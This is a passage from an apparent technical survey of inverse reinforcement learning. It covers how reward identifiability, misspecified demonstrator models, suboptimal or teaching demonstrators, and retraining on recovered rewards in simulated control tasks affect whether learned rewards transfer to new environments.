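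If the warm-up takes at most half of the n rounds, the worst loss across the available dynamics is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Adding more dynamics lengthens the warm-up but does not change this rate. By contrast, the paper's guarantee for cycling through the environments gets worse in proportion to the number of dynamics, because the observer keeps returning to environments where there is nothing left to learn.

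For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an additional bias term that does not shrink with n. This term comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any of the available ones. Better selection cannot reduce it, so the only remedy is a more varied set of environments.

The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions, in sets of ten dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, each method was tested on 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "even" sets, every pair of dynamics differed by about the same large amount. In the "uneven" sets, some dynamics were near-duplicates and others were isolated.

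| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the set of environments was even, taking turns among them did almost as well as active selection, so observing the demonstrator in several environments mattered more than choosing which ones. In the uneven sets, the choice made a clear difference. Behavioural cloning did better in both columns than inverse reinforcement learning from one fixed environment, so a reward learned in one environment was no more robust than a copied policy, contrary to the usual argument for learning rewards.

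In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the theorem does not cover the version used, which had no warm-up. The two-phase version caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The length of the warm-up required by the proof depends on unknown quantities, so the experiments used a third of the budget.

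The two selection rules also tend to select different mazes. Environment design avoids mazes with no reachable goal, since every policy does equally badly there, so the expected loss is close to zero. The information-gain rule often selected them. An entropy-regularised demonstrator that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which reveals that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. A person in an unsolvable maze might search systematically, give up or follow a habit, and the observer would then draw false conclusions about the reward. The advantage in these experiments may therefore depend on having simulated demonstrators.

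### Learning the reward and the new policy together

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where an observer has demonstrations from only one environment and records of behaviour from another, where the new agent will work. These records show which states followed which actions but contain no rewards, and the agent that produced them need not have performed well. The dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of randomness may all differ between the two environments.

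Their method resolves the ambiguity by assuming a value for the average reward in each state, as in the normalisation methods described earlier, rather than by comparing behaviour across environments. They then analyse how errors in estimating the normalised reward affect the new policy. The usual approach has two separate stages. The first estimates a long-run value q₁ from the demonstrations and converts it into a reward. The second treats this reward as correct and solves for the long-run value q₂ of each action in the new environment.

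Each stage has its own equation, and an estimate typically fails to satisfy it by some amount, called the residual. In the two-stage approach, any residual from the first stage becomes an error in the reward for the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve both equations together as a minimax problem, in which one set of functions represents the values and another is used to find the largest remaining residuals. A small error in q₁ still causes an error in the reward, which shifts the second equation. But that shift can be calculated from the first equation's residual and subtracted, so small errors in q₁ cancel to first order. The subtraction does not cancel errors in the estimated dynamics of the first environment.

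The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is optimal with an entropy bonus and that the chosen function classes contain the correct answers. It also assumes that the records adequately cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment, and that the demonstrations cover the situations the new policy will encounter. Under these assumptions, the bound on the squared error in q₂ shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from each environment. The bound on the policy's loss therefore shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

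They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations, and altered the clinical dynamics to create the new environment. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations, 25,000 of ordinary records and the lowest level of randomness in the new policy, the two-stage method had a squared error of 83.4 in the value of states. Solving the equations together reduced this to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two-stage method had often misestimated the value of its chosen treatments while still choosing nearly the right ones.

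One variant of the joint method recovered a reward with more than three times the squared error of the two-stage reward, yet its policy was as good as the best. A good policy in one new environment therefore doesn't require an accurate reward, even here, where the normalisation was correct by design. If the normalisation were wrong, joint estimation would give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

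### One reward in every environment

The results that combine demonstrators assume that the same reward produces the behaviour in each environment. Suppose that during the roadworks a coffee van parks on the back road, and the courier values it as much as saving 2.7 minutes at the moment of choosing. The log-odds during the roadworks are then −9.2 instead of −6.5. An observer who doesn't know about the van fits the line 8.8 − 36p and concludes that a jam takes 36 minutes longer than a clear run, when the true figure is 30. Once the van has gone, the observer will wrongly predict that the courier prefers the back road when jams occur on a quarter of days.

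The demonstrator must also know about the change and have adapted to it. A courier who hasn't heard about the roadworks will keep taking the motorway 83 per cent of the time, and the observer will infer that the courier doesn't mind jams. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single demonstrator in an environment that changes over time, so the observer doesn't have to assume that two people want the same thing. The demonstrator's aims must still stay the same while the environment changes, and the demonstrator needs enough time to adjust before the observer starts collecting data.

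With more environments, the observer can test the assumption as well as use it. A line can always be drawn through the results from two jam rates, so detecting the coffee van's effect takes a third. Suppose that in the third environment jams occur on 35 per cent of days and the van has gone. The observer's line predicts that the courier will take the motorway on 2 per cent of trips, but the actual figure is 8 per cent. The mismatch shows that something in the model is wrong, but the cause could equally be a change in the reward, a courier who misjudges the roads, or a mistaken rule for how rewards turn into choices.

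## Proofs about imperfect demonstrators and wrong models of behaviour

A courier who misjudges the roads can behave exactly like one with different preferences. Suppose jams occur on one day in five, but the courier believes they occur on two days in five. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the courier takes the motorway on 2 per cent of trips instead of 83 per cent. An observer who assumes that the courier knows the true jam rate will conclude that the courier values the back road 3.8 more than the motorway, perhaps out of a dislike of motorways, although the motorway is better by 1.6 under the courier's own reward. A new courier trained on the inferred reward repeats the mistake, and further demonstrations make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

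If the courier always takes the back road, assuming exact optimality excludes the courier's own reward from the feasible reward set. An entropy bonus allows for mistakes that become rarer as they lose more reward, but a false belief produces the same mistake every day.

### Which errors in the model are harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out when an observer can use the wrong behavioural model and still learn the right reward. Suppose the observer assumes model f, but the demonstrator follows model g. If the demonstrator's reward is r, the observer sees the policy g(r) and looks for a reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r). The model f is robust to the error if, for every r, every such r̂ is equivalent to r. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce every policy g produces, and that f would identify the reward well enough if f were the correct model.

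They use two standards of equivalence, both for the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. Two rewards are equivalent under the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stronger one if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
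| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy (an entropy bonus) | No simple description | Wrong weight on the bonus |

To see why the result for the optimality model holds, suppose the demonstrator followed some other rule, yet the observer always recovered a reward with the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's reward. The optimality model predicts the same behaviour for any two rewards with the same optimal policies. The other rule would therefore have to produce the behaviour that the optimality model predicts for the demonstrator's reward, so it would be the same rule.

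The Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification under the weaker standard, but an entropy-regularised demonstrator can still mislead an observer who assumes that model. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1 chooses between two junctions. One has two equally good exits, and the other has a single good exit but saves half a minute at once. Having two exits adds a bonus worth 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62 minutes, which is more than the half minute saved. The driver therefore picks the slower junction 53 per cent of the time, and the Boltzmann observer infers that the slower junction is better.

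Exact equivalence is a strict requirement, so Skalse and Abate also measure errors with the distance between rewards described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. With the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, the error stays below a small ε exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward close to the demonstrator's own. Apart from rescaling and differences that never affect behaviour in the environment, the two rewards may differ by up to about 2ε times the size of the demonstrator's reward.

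A small error in the predicted behaviour does not guarantee this. A courier who values each minute at a hundredth of the usual amount would take the motorway 50.4 per cent of the time, while one with the opposite reward would take it 49.6 per cent of the time. A shift of less than one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. They add that their proof depends on rewards very close to zero, which an observer could reasonably exclude by setting a minimum size.

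### Wrong discounting or wrong dynamics

The courier with the false belief about jams plans with one set of dynamics while the observer assumes another. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to an error of this kind, however small. The same holds for an error in the discount factor, as long as actions affect where the agent goes. In both cases, we cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the demonstrator's own reward is below 0.5.

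The proof builds on the earlier result that rewards which fit the same behaviour in one environment can be nearly opposite in another. Suppose the demonstrator plans with dynamics P, the observer assumes different dynamics P′, and someone then uses the inferred reward under a third set of dynamics, which can't match both P and P′. If the third set differs from P, two rewards that would lead the demonstrator to behave identically can be nearly opposite under it, so any single inferred reward is far from at least one of them. If it differs from P′, the same is true of the rewards that fit the demonstrations under the observer's assumptions.

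Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.89. Shaping the reward with a potential of 500 in one state does not change the demonstrator's behaviour, but under the assumed discount factor it acts as an extra reward of 5 for each arrival in that state. The tiny mistake in the discount factor causes a severe error, but this example, like the earlier constructions, depends on very large rewards.

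### Simplicity does not separate reward from planner

If the assumed model is likely to be wrong, one response is to learn it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone can't support this. They call the behavioural model a planner, meaning a function that turns a reward into a policy. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner always maps one to the other. Each of the following pairs sends the courier down the back road:

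| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Minus the minutes | Maximises the reward, but believes jams are twice as common as they are |
| Plus the minutes | Minimises the reward, with the same false belief |
| Zero | Takes the back road whatever the reward is |
| 1 for choosing the back road | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for choosing the back road | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

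Watching the courier in more environments doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a planner can specify a response to each environment. When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner-reward pair, and argue as follows.

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and this takes only a few lines of code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
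2. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore within a constant of the minimum complexity.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few more lines. Every reasonable explanation therefore has an opposite of similar complexity, like the first two rows of the table.

They also conjecture that reasonable pairs are substantially more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. The support for this is informal. A reasonable account of a person would need to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree within and across cultures about what counts as irrational.

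Three referees reviewed an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NIPS 2018). One objected that the constant in the argument had no upper bound, and that the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grows exponentially with it. The same referee questioned the assumption that reasonable pairs are complex, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing. Another pointed out that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. That is a fair defence of imitation, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

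The objection about the constant matters in practice. If an opposite pair needs ten more bits than the reasonable one, a standard simplicity prior favours the reasonable pair by about 1,000 to 1. Observations would never change these odds, because the two pairs make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, makes the same point about any two theories that predict the same data. It adds that the odds are irrelevant to prediction. But a machine that acts on the inferred reward is affected by them, because opposite rewards call for opposite actions.

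Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply, which they call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where those others go wrong. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. A more modest assumption is a limit on how badly the demonstrator performs.

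### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

If an observer knows that the courier on the back road is at most 2 worse than optimal, the courier's own reward becomes a candidate again, because the back road is only 1.6 worse than optimal under it. The reward for burning fuel is still excluded, because the back road is 4.5 worse than optimal under that reward.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use such limits alongside demonstrations from an optimal agent. As shown earlier, an optimal demonstrator without noise reveals only which actions are best. The amount c(s, a) by which an action is worse than the best one is zero for the actions it takes, but can be any non-negative number for the others. Now suppose the observer also watches a weaker demonstrator with policy π_i, whose value is at most ξ_i below the optimum from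 every starting state. Its shortfall is the discounted total of c over the actions it takes, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big] \le \xi_i \quad\text{for every state } s$$

If the weaker demonstrator always takes a particular action in some state, that action can be at most ξ_i worse than the best one. If it takes the action one time in ten, the limit is 10ξ_i. If an optimal courier always takes the motorway and a weaker one with a limit of 2 always takes the back road, the observer learns that the motorway is better by between 0 and 2. A weaker demonstrator adds no information if it behaves just like the optimal one, or if its limit is so loose that every reward satisfies it.

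These constraints affect only c, so weaker demonstrators limit how strong the preferences can be but don't remove potential shaping or the transfer failures it causes. The zero reward also satisfies every constraint.

Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set always takes at least as much data as learning from the optimal demonstrator alone, and can take much more when weaker demonstrators rarely take some actions. Sampling every state and action equally often is nearly the best possible strategy when the limits ξ_i are small compared with the probabilities of those rare actions.

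### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator altogether. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit ε_k on its suboptimality, and the observer keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits at once. To fix the scale, the rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Let d_k(s, a) be the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. A reward r is feasible if some function v of the state satisfies

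$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a] \quad\text{for all } s, a$$

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) \le \varepsilon_k \quad\text{for all } k$$

The first condition makes v at least as large as the optimal value. The second then keeps each demonstrator within ε_k of the optimum. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programme can search the set.

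A new demonstrator shrinks the set of rewards exactly when some reward still in the set would make that demonstrator more suboptimal than its declared limit, and otherwise leaves the set unchanged. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited N state-action pairs, and the new one spends a share α of its time on other pairs. A reward of 1/N on each visited pair makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but makes the new one suboptimal by α/N, so a declared limit below α/N rules this reward out. With 50 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the limit would have to be below 0.004.

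The advantage of linear constraints over fitting a single likelihood is clearest with two actions. Suppose one demonstrator takes the better action nine times in ten, with a declared limit of 0.1, while 20 others always take the worse action, with a limit of 1. Kim and colleagues use this kind of example to show that a maximum-entropy method can fail even when it treats demonstrators with tighter limits as less random. We calculate that if the method weights reward differences five times as heavily for the good demonstrator as for each bad one, the 20 bad ones still outweigh it, and the learned reward is higher for the worse action by 1, the largest difference allowed. Under the linear constraints, the good demonstrator alone ensures that the worse action's reward is higher by at most about 0.11, however many bad demonstrators there are.

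### Two guarantees and their limits

Kim and colleagues measure success by how suboptimal the true optimal policy π* could be under the rewards left in the set. Call the worst case the gap. Their first guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to π*:

$$\mathrm{Gap} \le \min_{w}\Big\{\Big\|\sum_k w_k d_k - d^*\Big\|_1 + \sum_k w_k\,\varepsilon_k\Big\}$$

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1, and d* is the optimal policy's share of time on each state-action pair. If a mixture differs from d* by 0.1 in total and its average limit is 0.05, the gap is at most 0.15.

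The second guarantee is meant for data with no near-optimal demonstrator. A reward is bad here if π* is suboptimal under it by more than δ. For each bad reward, the theorem requires another reward r′, under which π* is optimal, and a demonstrator that meets two conditions. The demonstrator's suboptimality under r′ must be within δ of its declared limit, and π* must outperform the demonstrator by more under the bad reward than under r′. The demonstrator's suboptimality under the bad reward then exceeds its limit, which rules that reward out. If every bad reward can be ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ.

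This condition is harder to meet than Kim and colleagues suggest when they describe it as requiring only sufficient coverage. If a reward is positive for an action π* never takes and zero otherwise, π* scores zero, so it can't outscore any other policy and the condition fails. The guarantee therefore holds only if δ is at least as large as the loss of π* under every such reward. In a one-step choice between two actions, that loss is 1, the largest possible, so the guarantee is vacuous.

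Better coverage alone can't always solve the problem. Suppose a delivery round starts at one of two junctions with equal probability, and the couriers' own reward is the same for the correct turn at each. One courier always turns correctly at the first junction and wrongly at the second, and another does the reverse, so each collects half the available reward. Each would still collect half if the wrong turns were rewarded instead. Any limits that allow the couriers' own reward therefore also allow its opposite.

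The constant reward is also always in the set, so Kim and colleagues choose from the remaining rewards the one that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over a baseline policy known to be poor.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent from one square to another. Demonstrators acted as if the portals they didn't know about did not exist. In one version, the k-th demonstrator knew k portals, so the last was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and every limit was 0.1. The table shows how suboptimal the true optimal policy was under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

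| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Linear constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Linear constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row improves even though no single demonstrator became any better. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The experiment did not run the stricter test of retraining a policy on the recovered reward and scoring it under the demonstrator's own reward.

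The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 2,000 arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model then scored two answers to each of 200 new problems, one correct and one with a single wrong tool name. With the linear constraints, it preferred the correct answer 63.7 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent after learning from five. With maximum entropy, it preferred the correct answer 32.3 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

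However, the new method also used a baseline answer that replaced every tool name with "unknown", and its objective rewarded the model for scoring demonstrations above that baseline. This signalled that "unknown" was bad, whereas the maximum-entropy method learned only from demonstrations full of that word. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the constraints.

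### Where the limits would come from

Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and young talents, and knows roughly how good each is. If speed were all that mattered, lap times could supply the limits, but then the team would already know the reward. If the drivers also care about tyre wear or safety, a gap in lap times doesn't measure the gap in reward. The limits are most plausible when someone can observe a total score, such as the final result of an unfamiliar game, without knowing what produced it.

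When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This again requires some independent measure of good performance. The observer also can't detect limits that are too tight by finding that no reward satisfies them, because the constant reward always does. For the courier on the back road, any limit from 1.6 to just below 4.5 keeps the courier's own reward and excludes the reward for burning fuel. A limit of 1 would exclude the courier's own reward as well, and the observer would have no sign of the mistake.

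Comparisons between demonstrators may be easier to obtain. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some margin adds another linear constraint. Kim and colleagues show that these margins add up along a chain. If A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3, which rules out the constant reward.

### Demonstrators who want to teach

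A demonstrator may also depart from optimal behaviour on purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to accept a small loss now if doing so helps the robot do better later.

In their example, a person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ = 0.49, a person working alone does best to make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes optimal behaviour then infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth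 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone working alone would do so only when θ is one half.

They also simulated a robot navigating a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot, starting from the centre, while it learned a reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone on what it had learned. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 known features, with 500 random sets of weights for each number of features. The experiment compared a person who maximised reward during the demonstration with one who balanced reward against showing the robot a mix of features close to what the true reward would produce on average.

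The main measure was regret, the value the robot lost under the true reward by acting on its estimate. A second measure compared the true and learned rewards directly, and a third compared the paths each would produce. The teaching demonstrations did significantly better on all three. In one illustrated case, the reward-maximising person went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited both good areas. The experiment does test whether the learned reward can be reused, but only from new starting squares in the same grid.

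The robot learned more even though its model of the teacher's behaviour was wrong, because the teacher chose actions that the robot would interpret usefully. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of optimality in the person. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show the robot which one is correct.

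## Experiments in simulated control: retraining on the recovered reward

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment reused its learned reward in a small grid, where a computer can find the optimal policy exactly. Simulated robots with legs and arms are a harder test, because neural networks represent both the policy and the reward, and no search is guaranteed to find the best policy. Many of these experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker, a Half-Cheetah, a four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. The demonstrator is usually another simulated policy, trained by reinforcement learning on the task's true reward, which is mainly for moving forwards. Researchers hide this reward from the learning algorithm and use it afterwards to score the result.

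Experiments can score either the learner at the end of the double loop, which tests imitation, or a policy retrained on the final learned reward, which tests that reward. Both scores are calculated with the true reward and look alike in a table, so they are easy to confuse.

### Scores for the learner

Ren and colleagues scored the learner in tests of two algorithms, HyPE and HyPER, that are covered by their theorem on competing with the demonstrator. HyPE trains on a mixture of the learner's and the demonstrator's data, and HyPER also plans inside a learned model of the environment. Each algorithm received 64 demonstrations on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. Behavioural cloning can match the demonstrator with that many, so they made the tasks harder by having the simulator sometimes take a random action. HyPER ran for 150,000 steps with five random seeds, and the other interactive methods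 ran for a million steps with ten. HyPE and HyPER reached the demonstrator's level much sooner than the standard game or FILTER, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. With only five demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest of the methods that do not learn a model, but HyPER did poorly, probably because it could not learn an accurate model from so little data.

Ren and colleagues also tested a large maze that an Ant must cross, using a standard dataset and five seeds. The standard game and FILTER both scored zero. HyPE did better but stayed below behavioural cloning until they added resets to the demonstrator's states. HyPER beat cloning without resetting the real environment, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. Swamy and colleagues had reported success with FILTER in large mazes, but Ren and colleagues explain that those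 results also relied on training with a mixture of data, which the earlier paper did not state explicitly.

These are good results for imitation, but the experiments did not include training a new policy on the final reward. Only one plot is relevant to distractor rewards. It covers the first 100,000 steps of the standard game and shows the reward player repeatedly reopening the gap between demonstrator and learner, so the learner was training on a reward that kept changing. The plot does not show whether any policy could have outscored the demonstrator on those rewards.

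### Retraining in the original environment

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested the learned reward by training a new policy on it from scratch, in the same environment. The demonstrators had trained for 50 million steps, and the learning algorithm received 100 trajectories from each. The algorithm was an improved version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used form of the double loop in which a neural network learns to tell the demonstrator's data from the learner's. The new policies were trained on the final reward it produced. On the Ant, the new policy's score was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies improved for a while and then levelled off below the demonstrator. Because the environment was the same, differences in dynamics cannot explain the failure.

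Sapora and colleagues suspect that retraining fails because of the inner loop, which trains the policy on the current reward. Older algorithms compute a best response to each reward, so they test every reward against a policy that fully optimises it. GAIL and its relatives save time by improving the policy only slightly in each round. In these experiments, the policy received a single gradient update in each of 2,441 rounds. The final reward therefore only has to improve a learner that already behaves much like the demonstrator. Suppose the learner walks well but leans slightly too far forwards. A reward for leaning back distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner, and one small update on that reward corrects the learner's posture, but a new policy that fully optimised the same reward would fall over backwards.

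A new policy trained on the recovered reward can fail because that reward is a distractor, for which the demonstrator is far from optimal. It can also fail because its erratic early behaviour takes it into states that the original learner stopped visiting long ago, and the reward network may no longer score those states sensibly.

In theory, the averaged reward keeps its guarantee when the policy player takes small steps instead of best responding, as long as that player also has no regret. But algorithms of this kind usually return the last reward network, which the guarantee does not cover.

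The repairs train the reward on a wider range of policies. A buffer keeps trajectories from all past learners, so the reward networks keep training on their early mistakes. Five learners and five reward networks run in parallel, and the final reward is the average of the five networks. The algorithm also restarts learners from scratch at random times, less often as training proceeds. The table shows how well the recovered reward correlated with the true reward in the states the learner visited.

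| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard loop, larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Standard loop with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard loop with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The restarts made the biggest difference. After a restart, an untrained policy has to learn from the reward, as it must in retraining, so this result supports the suspicion about the inner loop. A larger reward network did not help, so the original network was probably not too small. Correlation is only a rough guide, because harmless potential shaping can lower it too. Computing full best responses in every round would test the suspicion about the inner loop directly, but Sapora and colleagues expected this to require too much interaction.

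With the repairs, retraining gave much better policies, but it was still slow on Walker and Ant. They therefore added a potential-shaping term to speed up learning. They searched for the potential with evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations and moves towards the successful ones. In each generation, the search tried 64 slightly different potentials, trained a new policy with each, and favoured those whose policies improved fastest on the recovered reward. Three hundred generations require 19,200 training runs, so the search is practical only when simulation takes little compute, as they acknowledge. With the evolved term, the retrained Hopper and Humanoid matched or exceeded the demonstrator, and the Ant scored thousands of points more than with the standard loop's reward.

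### Wrong reward or unfinished search

The shaping term cannot change which policy is optimal, so whatever it added to the scores came from better optimisation, but the buffer and the restarts change the reward itself. The original failures could therefore have come from a wrong reward, an unfinished search, or both. Scoring the demonstrator and the retrained policy on the recovered reward would help to separate these explanations. If the retrained policy scores higher than the demonstrator but does badly under the true reward, the recovered reward is a distractor that favours different behaviour. If it scores lower than the demonstrator, the search failed, and the run is little evidence about the reward. Sapora and colleagues describe the failures only by their final performance, and suggest that the policies may have been stuck in local optima.

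*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of score for a much simpler task, in which a point must move to the centre of a square within five steps. There were four demonstrations, and the new starting positions did not overlap with theirs. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Learner | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
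|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |

With guided cost learning, an earlier maximum-entropy method, the learner imitated the demonstrations perfectly, but a new policy trained on the same reward in the same setting ended far from the goal. A new policy trained on the adversarial method's reward succeeded in that setting and failed only from new starting positions. That reward was high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave a policy starting between the arms no indication of which way to move.

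That failure occurred mostly because the new policy had not trained for long enough. The arms of the X met near the goal, so the reward was still highest in roughly the right place. When Szot and colleagues trained the policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the distance to the goal fell from 0.53 to 0.08. The small amount of data caused the problem indirectly, because the learned reward was based on four paths instead of the distance to the goal.

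BC-IRL avoids this by judging a reward by the policy it produces. The inner step improves the policy slightly on the current reward. The outer step compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's and adjusts the reward parameters ψ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\Big[\big(\pi_{\theta(\psi)}(s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

where θ(ψ) are the policy's parameters after the inner step. This requires differentiating through the policy update, to find how a change in the reward would have changed the resulting actions. Since the policy explores during training, the reward has to be useful in states that the demonstrator never visited.

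Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, with 100 demonstrations. When the targets came from the same region as in training, policies retrained on the adversarial method's reward succeeded 96 per cent of the time, and those retrained on BC-IRL's reward always succeeded. In the hardest test, the targets came from a cube with about 21 times the volume, and the success rates fell to 34 per cent for the adversarial method and 76 per cent for BC-IRL. Reusing the adversarial method's learned policy without retraining gave 38 per cent, and behavioural cloning gave 35 per cent, so retraining on the adversarial reward did no better than copying the demonstrator in this test. Retraining on that reward helped much more when the targets came from a moderately larger region than in training, where it succeeded 94 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the reused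 policy.

BC-IRL takes only one policy step per reward update, continuing from the previous policy each time. Retraining on its rewards still worked, so a short inner loop does not always make the reward unusable, at least when the task is to reach a target within 20 steps. The tests also changed only the starting positions and targets, not the dynamics.

### Changed bodies and mazes

The classic experiments with changed dynamics are in Fu, Luo and Levine's *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which compared a reward that depends only on the state with one that can also depend on the action. The smallest test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward, while the other version recovered a shaped reward that fitted the behaviour equally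 well. After the transition probabilities were changed, a policy retrained on the state-only reward was optimal, but one retrained on the shaped reward was only slightly better than random. An exact planner computed both policies, so the difference came from the rewards and not from incomplete policy optimisation. The shaped reward resulted from the shaping ambiguity described in the proofs, not from the short inner loop, so perfect best responses would not have removed it.

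In a second test, a point agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only the adversarial method with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The action-dependent rewards and a copied GAIL policy both led the agent towards the old route, which was now blocked.

The third test disabled and shrank two of the Ant's front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

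| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Adversarial method, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| Copied GAIL policy | −58.8 |

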